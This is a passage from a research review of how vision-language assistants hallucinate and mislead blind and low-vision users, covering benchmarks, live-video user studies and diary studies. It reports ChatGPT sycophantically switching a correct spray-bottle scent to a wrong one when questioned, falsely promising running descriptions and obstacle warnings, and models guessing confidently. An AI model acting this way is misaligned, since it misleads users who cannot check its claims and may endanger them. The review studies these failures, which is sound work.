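The prompt is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to live description. Murlidaran and Eckstein asked for a one-sentence best guess about what was happening. They also told the newer models to "avoid mentioning objects that do not aid in understanding the context". That instruction filters out mentions of objects such as a nonexistent chair in the corner of an office. A blind person asking for an overview of the office may most want to know about the furniture, since they are about to walk around it.

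### Video from blind people's cameras

*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes 530 videos, about 44 hours in all, that blind and low-vision people had shared on sites such as YouTube, Bilibili and Douyin. Many have blocked views or bad exposure, or were filmed with the camera upside down. Trained annotators filmed another 231 videos, imitating how blind people move and hold a camera. The whole collection has 14,526 annotations.

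The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the model answers a spoken-style question using the video up to that moment. In the second, it gives step-by-step guidance until the user reaches a goal, such as lining up the camera with a display. In the third, it must speak up unprompted when the user approaches stairs, a door, an obstacle or something else that matters for walking. GPT-5 graded the responses against reference answers. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

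| Model | Year | Questions | Guidance | Unprompted reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 62.9 | 51.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 58.8 | 43.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 56.6 | 43.5 | 19.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2025 | 39.5 | 20.1 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 38.9 | 27.1 | 11.8 |
| VideoLLM-online-8B | 2024 | 28.6 | 13.9 | 0.2 |

The first three are closed models, available only through their makers' services. Anyone can download the other three, which are much smaller than the best downloadable models. The gap on questions is large, but GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own, which may have raised its score. The reminder scores are harder to compare, because the closed models received one frame at a time, while most of the open ones also received the preceding video.

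These scores don't measure how often models hallucinate, because a low score can also mean that a model missed something, spoke too late, gave useless directions or assumed that the user could see. The reminder task doesn't penalize false warnings, since it scores only the moments when a warning was due. A model could therefore warn of a nonexistent step every few minutes without losing points. LiveCC, a model for live commentary, talked so much that it spoke during 75.8 per cent of the right moments, but it earned only 3.1 points because so little of what it said was relevant.

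The scores are also grouped by task, with no separate result for indoor scenes. The closest task is reminders about entrances and exits, which required the model to recognize nearby doors. GPT-5 scored 28.3 and the much smaller InternVL3.5-8B scored 37.0, so the closed models' advantage doesn't extend to everything a user might need indoors.

Liu and colleagues report severe hallucinations in the open models when a question conflicts with the scene, but they support this only with examples. In one, a user standing on a fixed staircase between escalators asked, "Why isn't this escalator moving? Is there a power outage?" InternVL3.5-8B suggested a malfunction or maintenance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B said the escalator might be out of service and told the user to ask the station staff. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both correctly described the user as being on fixed stairs with escalators to the sides.

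In that example, the user mistook a staircase for an escalator, and the open models repeated the wrong name and added a made-up fault to explain it. Under the strict definition, this isn't an object hallucination. The false premise in the question still clearly matters, because the models' answers built on it. The consequences could be as bad as those of an invented object if the user waits for stairs to start moving, or asks for an escalator that is already beside them.

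Another example makes the closed models look less dependable. A user wants to know how much time is left on a washing machine, and the reference answer is to move the camera closer. GPT-5 said it couldn't read the display and told the user how to move the camera. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that 25 minutes remained. Liu and colleagues treat both as suitable replies to a blind user, but if the display was as hard to read as the reference answer implies, Gemini's number was probably a guess.

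### Questions about absent objects

In *EGOILLUSION*, Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI models hallucinate when answering questions about video. They collected more than 1,400 first-person videos of activities such as cooking, painting and assembling furniture, and wrote 8,000 questions, many of them designed to mislead. They made some of the misleading questions by replacing the object in an ordinary question with something that never appears in the video. "Where did the person leave their keys?" might become "Where did the person leave their hat?" Some questions called for a yes or no. For those that called for a free answer, another language model judged whether the response assumed that the object existed.

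On these questions about absent objects, GPT-4o (2024) was right 54.2 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) 53.9 per cent. The best model, VideoLLaMA3 (2025), reached only 60.1 per cent. Random guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the models were only slightly better than chance at recognising that an object was absent. When Gemini and another model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, got yes-or-no questions wrong, they had usually answered "yes".

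A second kind of misleading question swaps the object a person is using for another one in the same scene. A cook might be holding a knife while the question asks about a pan on the stove. Gemini answered 64.9 per cent of these questions correctly and GPT-4o 62.1 per cent. A model that accepts the question is wrong about what happened, but because the pan exists, a strict count of absent objects would leave the mistake out.

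The models did better when they only had to identify objects. On that task, GPT-4o scored 73.9 per cent, MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 69.5 per cent and Gemini scored 68.1 per cent. People scored 88.4 per cent. Across all the tasks, people averaged 86.1 per cent and the best model averaged 59.4 per cent. People's errors show that some questions were difficult or ambiguous, but they can't account for a gap of nearly 27 points.

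Much of the footage in *EGOILLUSION* comes from kitchens and other rooms, so it is closer to indoor use than a test of street navigation would be. But the scores combine indoor and outdoor videos, and sighted people wore the cameras. They looked at what they were doing, so the important objects were usually in view. A blind person's footage could show those objects less clearly or less often, and a blind person is also more likely to accidentally ask about something that isn't there.

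Science journalist Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, describes a study by Anders Søgaard and colleagues that deliberately included pictures and videos without enough information to answer the questions about them. The sensible response to many such questions is to decline to answer. Søgaard told her that the hardest questions repeatedly received the most confident answers. Hildebrandt writes that the study covered 13 models, but *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), the paper reporting the study, puts the number at 12, all of which anyone can download.

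In one of the paper's examples, the question is what is written on a parcel. The video doesn't show enough to tell, and the correct response is to say so, but the model answered "Amazon". That is a reasonable guess, but it could lead a user to open someone else's parcel. CHAIR would not count this as an error, because the parcel is real and only the text on it is invented.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested models on VizWiz, a collection of photos that blind people took of things they wanted to know about, along with their questions. PaliGemma, a Google model from 2024, scored highest at both describing the photos and answering the questions, with 75.6 per cent accuracy on the questions. But it had already seen VizWiz material in training, and Augustin and colleagues often misled the same model with photos they had chosen. Its accuracy fell to 16.9 per cent when Karamolegkou and colleagues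 translated the VizWiz questions into 34 other languages. A good average on VizWiz is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will report false objects, or of how well it will serve someone who doesn't speak English.

### Blurred and badly framed pictures

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s trained by non-disabled people*, tested how much picture quality matters by comparing captions for poor and good pictures of household products. They used 1,859 VizWiz photos that most human helpers had been able to describe, so a failure usually meant that the model had missed something a person could see. They recorded the product, brand and variety in each photo and checked 7,436 captions by hand. The table gives the percentage of captions that identified the product correctly.

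| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Llama 3.2 90B (2024) | Molmo 72B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
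| Any fault | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

GPT-4.1 was wrong about one in 67 clear photos and one in four faulty ones. Nearly 60 per cent of the faulty photos had more than one fault, and on those GPT-4.1 was right 69.4 per cent of the time.

The paper's statistical analysis found that blur reduced the odds of a correct answer by 88.3 per cent, bad framing by 84.5 per cent and rotation by 79.5 per cent. The chance of a correct answer falls by less than these figures suggest. For GPT-4.1 and a simple package, the analysis puts the odds on a clear photo at about 38 to 1, or a 97 per cent chance of a correct answer. Blur lowers the odds to about 4.5 to 1, or an 82 per cent chance.

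Most of these errors are not hallucinated objects. Every photo contained a product, and the researchers excluded pictures of rooms. They also marked a caption wrong if it left out the brand or flavour, or if it called fried chicken grilled. The study is good evidence that poor pictures cause misrecognition and omissions, but only indirect evidence that they cause a model to invent things.

The captions show models filling gaps with guesses, some of them correct. GPT-4.1 and Gemini identified a pack of Tide Pods from the fragments "Tid" and "DS". Molmo read the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk but named the wrong brand, Horizon Organic. Users hear correct and incorrect guesses in the same confident tone.

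Before testing the models, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 BLV people in the United States who regularly used AI to describe images. Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process. Most needed two or three attempts. Even when a tool told them a photo was poor, they were on average only slightly to somewhat confident that they knew why. Someone who can't tell whether a picture is blurred doesn't know whether to expect GPT-4.1's accuracy on clear photos or on faulty ones.

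The participants also rated how often they met different errors when identifying products, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Missing information had the highest average, 3.82, close to "occasionally". Extra, incorrect details averaged 3.01, and completely made-up captions 2.66, between "very rarely" and "rarely". People can only report the errors they discover. A missing flavour or brand name is obvious to the person who asked for it, but invented details are harder to notice, and more than half of the participants said they rarely or never asked a sighted person to check a product description. Invented details are therefore probably more frequent than these ratings suggest.

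Some of the errors participants had discovered were absurd, such as a tool describing green beans as spark plugs. The plausible errors were more dangerous. One participant's tool described canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is severely allergic to peaches.

### How the set-up changes the rate

Differences between the tests must explain most of the variation in hallucination rates, because the results don't fit well with the idea that newer models hallucinate less. Murlidaran and Eckstein found no hallucinations from an early Gemini model and very few from GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which are at least as recent, failed on nearly half of the questions about absent objects in *EGOILLUSION*.

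The hallucination rate depends a good deal on the prompt. In tests by Seth and colleagues, GPT-4o scored almost 20 points lower when answering questions that mentioned absent objects than when identifying objects, although the videos came from the same collection. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the false premise may not explain the whole drop. Still, telling a model to leave out unimportant objects lowers the rate, while asking it about an absent object raises the rate.

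Results also depend on the pictures tested. The product photos give the clearest evidence of this because the models and instructions stayed the same while picture quality changed. Murlidaran and Eckstein found that their newer models did equally well on film stills and COCO photos, but that is weak evidence of how they would do on pictures from a blind person's camera, because nearly all of the stills and photos were carefully composed.

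The effect of definitions is easiest to see in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (October 2025). Kim, An and colleagues wanted to train an automatic judge of guidance for blind and low-vision (BLV) people. They gave three open models from 2023 and 2024 clear photos of indoor and outdoor scenes with requests such as "Sit on the chair in the kitchen", and GPT-4o mini revised the responses. A small group of BLV people had helped to decide what good guidance should contain, but 25 sighted people did the large-scale marking.

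The markers found hallucinations in nearly 1,000 responses. The study collected 2,112 marked responses, so the rate was a little under half if both counts refer to the same set. But Kim and colleagues defined hallucination to include irrelevant information, steps in the wrong order and repeated content, so a response that correctly mentioned the same table twice could count. Murlidaran and Eckstein would have counted none of these, so both results could be accurate for the same model.

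Longer answers widen the gap further. The responses in the guidance study described the scene, listed obstacles and then gave several steps with distances and directions, so each one contained many more details that could be false than a one-sentence caption does. If each detail had the same 5 per cent chance of being false, a caption with two details would have a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and a set of directions with 15 would have a 54 per cent chance, as in the earlier calculation.

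A broad quality score is a weak guide to whether a response contains hallucinations. In the same study, the markers' overall rating of a response correlated strongly with whether it contained enough information (0.85), but much less with the absence of hallucinations (0.35). Kim and colleagues suggest that this is partly because markers judged hallucination as present or absent and everything else on a five-point scale. Even so, a model could raise its overall rating by saying more, which would also give it more chances to name something that isn't there.

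The closed models' advantage also depends on the test. GPT-4o scored 17 points above the best open model on the *VIABench* questions, but the open MiniCPM-o 2.6 matched it on *EGOILLUSION*, averaging 58.9 per cent to GPT-4o's 58.8. Yes-or-no questions may hide differences between models, since even a poor model gets about half of them right. GPT-5, as the judge, may also have given GPT-4o credit for its more helpful phrasing.

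Newer models have probably improved on all of these tests. GPT-5 scored about six points higher than GPT-4o on the *VIABench* questions. The most recent models in any of the studies, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025, and Gemini 4 Live is newer. But a blind person who asks it for an overview of an unfamiliar room may be holding the camera badly, wants a full list of the furniture, and might also ask about a door that isn't there. The very low hallucination rate for one-sentence captions of well-composed pictures reflects none of these difficulties, so it is best read as a lower limit on the rate that person would encounter.

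## What goes wrong indoors when blind people use live video AI

Benchmarks test only the model's answers, so researchers have to watch blind people use the tool to learn what they do after hearing a false one. Chang and colleagues observed blind and low-vision people using ChatGPT's live video mode for everyday tasks in and around a building. Some of the errors they recorded were hallucinated objects, but most were other kinds, and a user who can't see the room would have trouble telling which kind an error was.

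### Eight people and nine tasks

The eight participants ranged in age from 18 to their early seventies. Six were blind and two had low vision, and all but one already used apps such as Seeing AI or Be My AI. Each spent two hours on the study. Four of the nine tasks involved handheld objects: a souvenir cup, two spice bottles, four spray bottles, and a selection of juice cartons and chocolate bars. In three more tasks, set indoors, participants had to find a folded umbrella in a room, find the stairs or elevator on the same floor, and learn enough about an atrium to discuss its design with sighted friends. The last two were outdoors.

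The indoor tasks would have been easy for a sighted person. The umbrella lay on a table in front of the participant, and the stairs and elevator were in plain view about six metres to the left of the starting point. Two researchers accompanied each participant, intervened to keep them safe when necessary, and supplied details that ChatGPT couldn't. After each task, they asked the participant what errors they had noticed.

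Chang and colleagues didn't count errors or collect trust ratings, and they didn't expect everyone to finish every task, so the study gives no error rate. Even a count would have been imprecise. If something happens to one of eight participants, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of similar users it would affect runs from under 1 per cent to about 53 per cent. The product was also only months old. The sessions are good evidence that these errors happen to real users in ordinary rooms, and they show how the conversations unfolded. Users would probably discover fewer errors at home than in the sessions, because nobody at home asks about errors and there may be no sighted person to consult.

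### What the users came to believe

The table sorts the main indoor errors by what the user heard.

| What the user heard | What was true | Object hallucination in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| The umbrella might be in a bed or on a coat rack | The room had neither | The bed, yes; the coat rack was only a suggestion |
| There is a staircase behind you | No staircase was behind her | Unclear; it may have been a real staircase in the wrong place |
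| The elevator should be behind the door | The door was an ordinary wooden one | No; it was a guess about something out of view |
| The spray bottle is peppermint citrus | It was ruby grapefruit | No; the bottle was real and the scent was wrong |
| I'll tell you when I see it | ChatGPT stayed silent | No; it was a false statement about the assistant |

The clearest hallucination is a bed, which ChatGPT implied was there when it told one participant, P3, that the umbrella was "inside your bed". It asked P1, "Could it be on a coat rack?" A sighted person would treat this question as brainstorming, because they could see whether the room had a coat rack, but a blind person in an unfamiliar room could reasonably assume that the assistant had seen one through the camera.

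The same kind of guessing was useful to P4. ChatGPT suggested that she check near the door, under the table, or in a bag or drawer, and she thought these were good ideas. A guess about what might be in a drawer is useful because a camera can't see inside, whereas there is no use in guessing about a coat rack that the camera could have shown was there or not.

Chang and colleagues don't record how P1 responded to the coat rack. P3 asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times until she located it. This turned a conversational assistant into a simple detector, but it also gave the model many chances to be wrong, as a long description does. ChatGPT also kept poor track of the search, sending P3 and P6 back to places they had already checked. A later research system, *StateScribe* (2026), uses spatial and temporal memory to describe what has changed when a user returns to a place.

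The false staircase is harder to classify. ChatGPT told P2, "I see a staircase behind you", and suggested taking it down to the first floor. She was pointing the camera forward, and the researchers' video showed no staircase behind her. If this happened during the hallway task, as seems likely, a real staircase was nearby, and ChatGPT may have described it from an earlier view but got its position wrong. It may equally have hallucinated a staircase. Either error would have misled P2, and a wrong belief about where stairs begin is dangerous. The paper doesn't report whether she turned round.

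P7, a 24-year-old who had never used an app of this kind, was facing a wooden door when ChatGPT told her that the elevator should be behind it. She asked how it knew, and it replied that it had "assumed it based on typical building layouts" and that a sign or button panel would confirm the guess. She learned it was a guess before she acted on it, but the suggested confirmation required sight. Users can't rely on asking, because the model generates its explanation in the same way as its first answer and could have given a false reason.

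In *Check Now, Can You See It?*, Zeidieh and Seo (2025), both blind travellers, describe testing four live assistants themselves. One assistant kept describing an elevator as being behind some trash bins when it was not.

ChatGPT changed a correct answer to a wrong one when P7, a participant sorting four spray bottles, questioned it. She held two bottles, both ruby grapefruit, and ChatGPT identified them correctly. She then asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, a scent that none of the four bottles had. It replied that they were peppermint citrus if the label said so. When she asked what the label said, it answered that the scent was "definitely peppermint citrus". When she asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, it apologized for having misspoken.

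This exchange comes close to isolating sycophancy, because the bottles stayed the same while the user's apparent belief changed. One conversation can't rule out a change in the camera view, but the replies followed her suggestion so closely that sycophancy is a much more likely explanation. "What scent is this?" is therefore a safer way to ask for a second reading than "Are you sure it's not peppermint citrus?", which gives the model a wrong answer to repeat.

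P7 concluded that ChatGPT "has a tendency to say yes to what you say". She thought it did the same with signs, assuming there were some if she asked whether there were any. That would produce object hallucinations in the strict sense, although the paper quotes no conversation in which this happened.

ChatGPT also broke promises to speak up, though these failures involved no false object. P1 said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, then said nothing while he turned the bottle all the way round. He inferred that it couldn't read the label. P5 said he doubted that ChatGPT was watching continuously. It assured him that it could describe what it saw as he moved, without specific questions. He told the researchers "It's lying to me" after he panned the camera and heard nothing.

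All eight participants tried to get a running description, and none succeeded. Six asked ChatGPT whether it could provide one, and it falsely assured them that it could. These assurances could be more dangerous than an invented coat rack. P4, for example, asked ChatGPT to tell her when there were obstacles in the way. A user who believes that it will do so may take silence to mean that the path is clear. If the path is blocked, the user has a false belief about the room but no description to check.

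ChatGPT also used general knowledge to fill in details about packages. When P4 held up the two spice bottles with the ingredients out of view and asked what they contained, ChatGPT listed what such seasonings usually contain. She asked it to check the label, and it repeated much the same list and asked whether she could read the label herself. When P3 asked about the calories in the juice, ChatGPT said a serving typically has 150 to 170. According to the paper's task description, two of the cartons had 100 calories and the third had 35. ChatGPT did signal that it was guessing, with words such as "usually" and "typically". P4 noticed and complained that she had asked for specifics and received generalities.

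### What worked

ChatGPT did much better when the object was still and the relevant side faced the camera. P8's three chocolate bars met both conditions, and ChatGPT read their cocoa percentages correctly. When glare hid the label on P5's chocolate bar, ChatGPT told him to tilt the bar away from the light, confirmed that the view had improved, and read the label. A photo app would have required a new picture for each attempt. ChatGPT also used general knowledge to help with the souvenir cup. It named the city, described the landmarks on the side, and explained that a baseball probably stood for the local team.

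ChatGPT also gave some useful help with finding places. P2, who has some vision in one eye, wanted to find the front door but couldn't make out the glass doors ChatGPT described. When she asked for another landmark, it told her to head towards a bright area. She reached the door by following the light and listening for people coming in. This worked because she could check the description against what she saw and heard.

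Other participants also combined ChatGPT with their existing skills. In the umbrella room, they ran their hands along walls and tables and asked ChatGPT about each spot. In the hallway, they asked about signs and elevators but seldom about obstacles that a cane would find. P5 used his hearing as well as the descriptions, and regarded the tool as an aid that could never replace mobility skills. These habits limit how much users rely on the assistant, even if they don't know how accurate it is.

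Chang and colleagues quote examples of false objects but don't attribute any to the atrium. ChatGPT may have described it well, or errors may have gone unnoticed because the participants had nothing to find there and little reason to check what they heard. If ChatGPT had described a sculpture or a row of plants that wasn't there, they would probably have passed the mistake on to their friends.

### A cheerful voice and a hidden warning

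The evidence about trust in these sessions comes from what participants said. At first, the voice made ChatGPT feel like a person. P5 liked how cheery and realistic it sounded, and P2 preferred it to video calls with human helpers because it had no delays or glitches. But P5 later said the voice "tricks you into thinking it's a human being" and creates a "false sense of security". By his account, he noticed that he had trusted it too much only after learning that some of what he had believed was wrong.

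ChatGPT also kept the same tone when its guidance was bad, telling people that they were doing great or were almost there after it had misdirected them. P3 worried that someone could hear this encouragement while about to step off an edge. A human guide who is unsure of the way usually sounds unsure, which helps the listener decide how much to rely on each direction, but a voice that is always cheerful doesn't provide that clue.

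By the end, several participants had become wary. P4 said she wouldn't use such tools in their current state, and P6 said she didn't really trust ChatGPT because she put safety above convenience. P7 wanted yes-or-no answers. P5 said he would rather have "no information at all than misleading information". Hallucinated objects were one reason for this wariness. Another was that ChatGPT kept asking participants to look at signs and labels for it, even after they explained that they couldn't see. Six of the eight found these requests confusing or frustrating. When ChatGPT told P2 to ask someone nearby, she said that a blind person might feel dismissed.

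These remarks support the idea that discovering errors lowers trust, but the tasks made errors unusually easy to discover. For example, someone searching for an umbrella can tell whether they have found one.

When a user started ChatGPT's video mode on a phone, an on-screen warning told people not to use it for live navigation or for decisions that could affect their health or safety. The warning disappeared quickly and screen readers couldn't access it, so blind users couldn't read it, though they were more likely than sighted users to walk where ChatGPT told them. ChatGPT still gave them directions when they asked.

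### How many errors users notice

An earlier study, *WorldScribe* (Chang, Liu and Guo, 2024), allows a rough comparison between the errors people heard and those they noticed. It tested an app that describes the surroundings continuously, without waiting for a question. A fast object detector supplies short labels, and two vision-language models add slower, fuller descriptions. Six blind and low-vision people used the app in a lab, in hallways and in a place they chose, for about ten minutes each time.

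The researchers compared 2,350 descriptions with the matching camera frames and found 370 (15.7 per cent) wrong. If the users heard all of these during their roughly three hours of combined use, they heard an average of about two a minute. Yet they generally considered the app accurate and based their doubts on a few incidents, such as being told of motorcycles in a lobby and bikes in an office.

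A blind user can doubt a report of a motorcycle in a lobby without seeing the room, but an extra chair or a misnamed cabinet would sound normal. The motorcycles may not have been hallucinations in the strict sense, because one of the VLMs, GPT-4V, sometimes mistook a clutter of folding chairs for motorcycles or bicycles. Language priors also affected what the app searched for. A language model listed targets for the detector based on the user's goal, and sometimes included things, such as a museum or an exhibition, that weren't in that building.

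Some users tested the app themselves. Two held a hand in front of the camera, and one of them was impressed when the app described her rings. Another held up his eye drops and lost confidence when it didn't mention them. These tests are sensible, but they only work with objects the user already knows are there. They can reveal that the app missed or misnamed an object, but not whether it is describing furniture across the room that isn't there. If the app passes, users could also come to trust descriptions they haven't tested.

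The cane was a better check. One participant heard the app mention an exit and some chairs together, and when his cane hit the stack of chairs, he knew he was going the right way.

A more recent system, *TouchScribe* (2026), describes objects as the user touches or holds them. Eight people tried it while seated at a table with the same kinds of cups, bottles and snacks that Chang and colleagues used. The more detailed descriptions, which GPT-4o wrote, were right 93 per cent of the time, but text readings were right only 68 per cent of the time, mainly because the labels curved round bottles. Two people failed to sort the spray bottles after hearing false or incomplete readings.

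One of the common errors in *TouchScribe* was an object hallucination in which the system sometimes described a computer mouse when users rested their hands on the table. A language prior is a plausible cause, since a hand lying flat on a table often has a mouse under it. This is also one of the few invented objects that a blind person could rule out immediately, by feeling the bare table. Participants rated the system's accuracy at 5.5 out of 7 on average. The sample has the same mix of men and women, blind and low-vision people, and ages as the ChatGPT study, so some or all of the participants may be the same people. Agreement between the two studies therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

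### Gemini Live and camera glasses

Zeidieh and Seo, who both have a little sight in one eye, tested Gemini Live, ChatGPT, Grok and the live mode of Meta's glasses. They met weekly online for six months and then spent three hours together on a university campus, looking for a building, a recycling bin and a bus. They judged Gemini and Grok the most accurate, and the glasses the most convenient because they left both hands free.

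In Zeidieh and Seo's tests, the best results came from agreeing a trigger phrase with the assistant, such as "check now", then stopping, pointing the camera at the likely spot, tilting it up slightly and saying the phrase. Checking while walking was unreliable, and the assistants sometimes described a scene the user had already passed, which supports the earlier inference that delay can make a true description false. The pair tested Gemini 2.5 Pro well before Google launched Guided Vision, and their tasks were mostly outdoors, so their ranking is weak evidence about current products in a kitchen or an office.

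Most of the controlled evidence on glasses concerns picking things up. In *NaviSense*, Sridhar, Qiao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 blind and low-vision people to find milk, party cups and pasta on a shelf of eight household items. With Ray-Ban Meta glasses, participants retrieved the right item 55.9 per cent of the time and touched an average of 4.37 wrong ones. With Be My AI, which works from single photos, they succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time and touched an average of 2.65 wrong items. With the researchers' own app, which guided the hand with sound and vibration, they succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time.

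The glasses took 41 seconds and Be My AI took 64, but participants rated the glasses 1.90 out of 5 and Be My AI 3.81. Accuracy probably mattered because someone picked up the wrong packet with each mistake. The item was always somewhere on the shelf, so the experiment couldn't test whether the glasses would report pasta that wasn't there.

There is still little broader evidence on glasses. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) lists a study of LifeInsight in which 13 blind and low-vision people succeeded in 63 of 78 everyday visual tasks. That count leaves out any hallucinated objects that didn't interfere with the task. The survey's entry on Meta's glasses for people with vision impairments discusses prospective uses and isn't a user test.

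### An assistant that admits uncertainty

P5 preferred silence to misleading information. *Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a prototype live assistant that comes close to speaking only when it has good evidence. It states its most certain claims directly, adds a phrase such as "I think" to important but uncertain ones, and withholds the rest. Nine blind and low-vision people compared it with Be My AI and with Doubao, a Chinese app that offers live video chat, in 243 trials of following routes and picking out objects. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of participants who reached an indoor destination within four minutes.

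| Measure | Prototype | Doubao | Be My AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on uncluttered indoor route | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| Success on cluttered indoor route | 89 | 67 | 0 |
| Correct object identifications (%) | 94 | 89 | 31 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 5.11 | 3.33 |

About 11 per cent of Doubao's object identifications were confident but wrong, compared with about 3 per cent of the prototype's. Doubao's total error rate was also about 11 per cent, so it seems to have given almost no warning of its mistakes. The prototype was right 96 per cent of the time when it was confident and 81 per cent when it hedged, so its hedging was a useful sign that it was more likely to be wrong. One participant said she knew to double-check when she heard "I'm not sure".

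In a test on the cluttered indoor route, removing the rule about uncertainty lowered trust from 6.22 to 4.67 and raised the average time from 96 to 127 seconds. This is better evidence than the comparison between products, which differ in many ways. Be My AI's trust score, for instance, must be low partly because nobody finished a route with it in time. Users rated the same app fairly well in the shelf experiment, where it had no such disadvantage.

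Users can trust an assistant more without getting better at judging when it is right. About a fifth of the prototype's directions disagreed with the best route, yet its users gave it close to the maximum trust score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trust rating alone can't show whether users' trust is well calibrated. When an assistant hedges some of its claims, people may too readily believe the rest, including the 4 per cent of confident claims that are false.

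Not everyone shares P5's preference for silence. In *Audo-Sight* (2026), eight legally blind people tried a system that answers quickly, then corrects itself if a slower model gives a different answer. They preferred this to waiting for a more accurate first answer. But they took part remotely, with prepared pictures and simulated situations, so a wrong first answer had no consequences. Someone walking through a real room might act on it before the correction came.

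## Errors and trust ratings in diaries of everyday use

Chang and colleagues watched each participant for two hours. Other researchers have asked blind and low-vision users to keep diaries, to learn how often people encounter errors in everyday life and how much they trust the descriptions. A typical entry contains a photo, the app's description and the user's ratings, so the researchers can later check the description against the photo. Two such studies, one with an older captioning model and one with GPT-4o, found that both the descriptions and users' trust in them had improved. But GPT-4o often answered follow-up questions incorrectly, and most of those errors probably didn't lead to a low trust rating.

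### Captions without conversation

In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave 16 people an iPhone app that worked like the scene mode of Seeing AI. The user took a photo and heard a description from a Microsoft captioning model. The app could detect text but not read it, and it couldn't answer questions. Participants submitted 316 usable entries over two weeks.

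Two researchers scored the descriptions from 1 to 3 by how well they matched what a sighted person would see. Only 101 descriptions (32 per cent) scored 3, which meant that they mostly matched. Participants rated their trust in each description on a four-point scale, and the average was 2.43, between "a little" and "somewhat".

These ratings didn't consistently follow accuracy, because people could often use a poor description. Someone holding a shirt can feel that it is a shirt and may only need to hear its colour. In 38 entries, participants tested the app on things they already knew. One man photographed his kitchen sink and was disappointed that the description left out the dishes and silverware.

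Another participant wanted to go into a chapel alone and used the app to check whether anyone was inside. The description didn't mention people, so she concluded that the chapel was empty. This was risky because the model described only a third of the photos well.

### One sentence from GPT-4o

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, repeated the study with a VLM. The same researcher led both studies but used a shorter surname on the first paper. From October to December 2024, 20 people used the VisionPal app for two weeks each. It sent their photos to GPT-4o, gave them a one-sentence description, and let them ask questions about the picture. They used it 551 times, started 375 conversations and asked 626 questions.

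The researchers counted the hallucinations in each first description. They defined a hallucination as any information without matching visual evidence, which covers much more than invented objects. In their example, a photo taken on a plane shows an overhead bin labelled 13F and 13D. A description that gives the seat as 12B contains one hallucination, and one that also gets the colour of a suitcase wrong contains two.

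Of the 550 descriptions with a score, 505 (91.8 per cent) had no hallucinations, 41 had one, and four had more. One of those four contained a misrecognition of a real object, describing a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

GPT-4o clearly describes photos better than the older model did, but the rise from 32 to 91.8 per cent exaggerates the improvement. Descriptions lost marks for leaving things out in the first study, but only for false statements in the second. "A kitchen with a table" would get full marks in the second study for a photo of a cluttered kitchen, but it might get a 1 or a 2 in the first. The prompt also kept GPT-4o's descriptions short by asking for one sentence and excluding anything that would be obvious to a blind person.

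### Wrong answers to follow-up questions

The researchers judged that the photos contained enough evidence to answer 549 of the 626 follow-up questions, and then sorted the app's responses to those 549.

| Response | Number | Share of 549 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57 |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6 |
| Partly incorrect | 43 | 8 |
| Incorrect | 79 | 14 |
| Abstained | 59 | 11 |
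| Ignored the question | 4 | 1 |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3 |

The paper's headline error rate of 22.2 per cent combines incorrect and partly incorrect answers, 122 in all. Partly incorrect answers may be more dangerous than fully incorrect ones. If a user hears cooking instructions with one wrong temperature, the sensible steps around it make it more believable.

The 22.2 per cent is a share of all answerable questions, including the 81 that got no answer. Of the 468 answers people heard, 26.1 per cent contained something false. Neither figure includes the 77 unanswerable questions, such as those where the photo was too blurred or missed the relevant object. A model is most likely to guess on questions like these. If the app gave false answers to all of them, the rate for all 626 questions would be 31.8 per cent. If it gave none, the rate would be 19.5 per cent.

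Abstentions did little to help users tell good answers from bad ones. Most occurred when GPT-4o seemed to treat the content as sensitive, which it did inconsistently. It refused to read details from one participant's letter but read another's in full, including his salary payments. When text was unreadable, it gave a confident-sounding answer instead of abstaining. A user who noticed the refusals might reasonably assume that the app abstained whenever it was uncertain, and so trust its other answers too much. One participant, P8, wanted the app to indicate when it was uncertain and then give its best guess.

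### Misread labels and invented objects

People asked about text and graphics more than anything else, and GPT-4o did worst on those questions. Of 156 such questions, it gave false information in response to 54 (34.6 per cent) and abstained on 28. It gave 118 answers, so 46 per cent of its answers about text and graphics contained an error, compared with 19 per cent of its answers to all other kinds of question.

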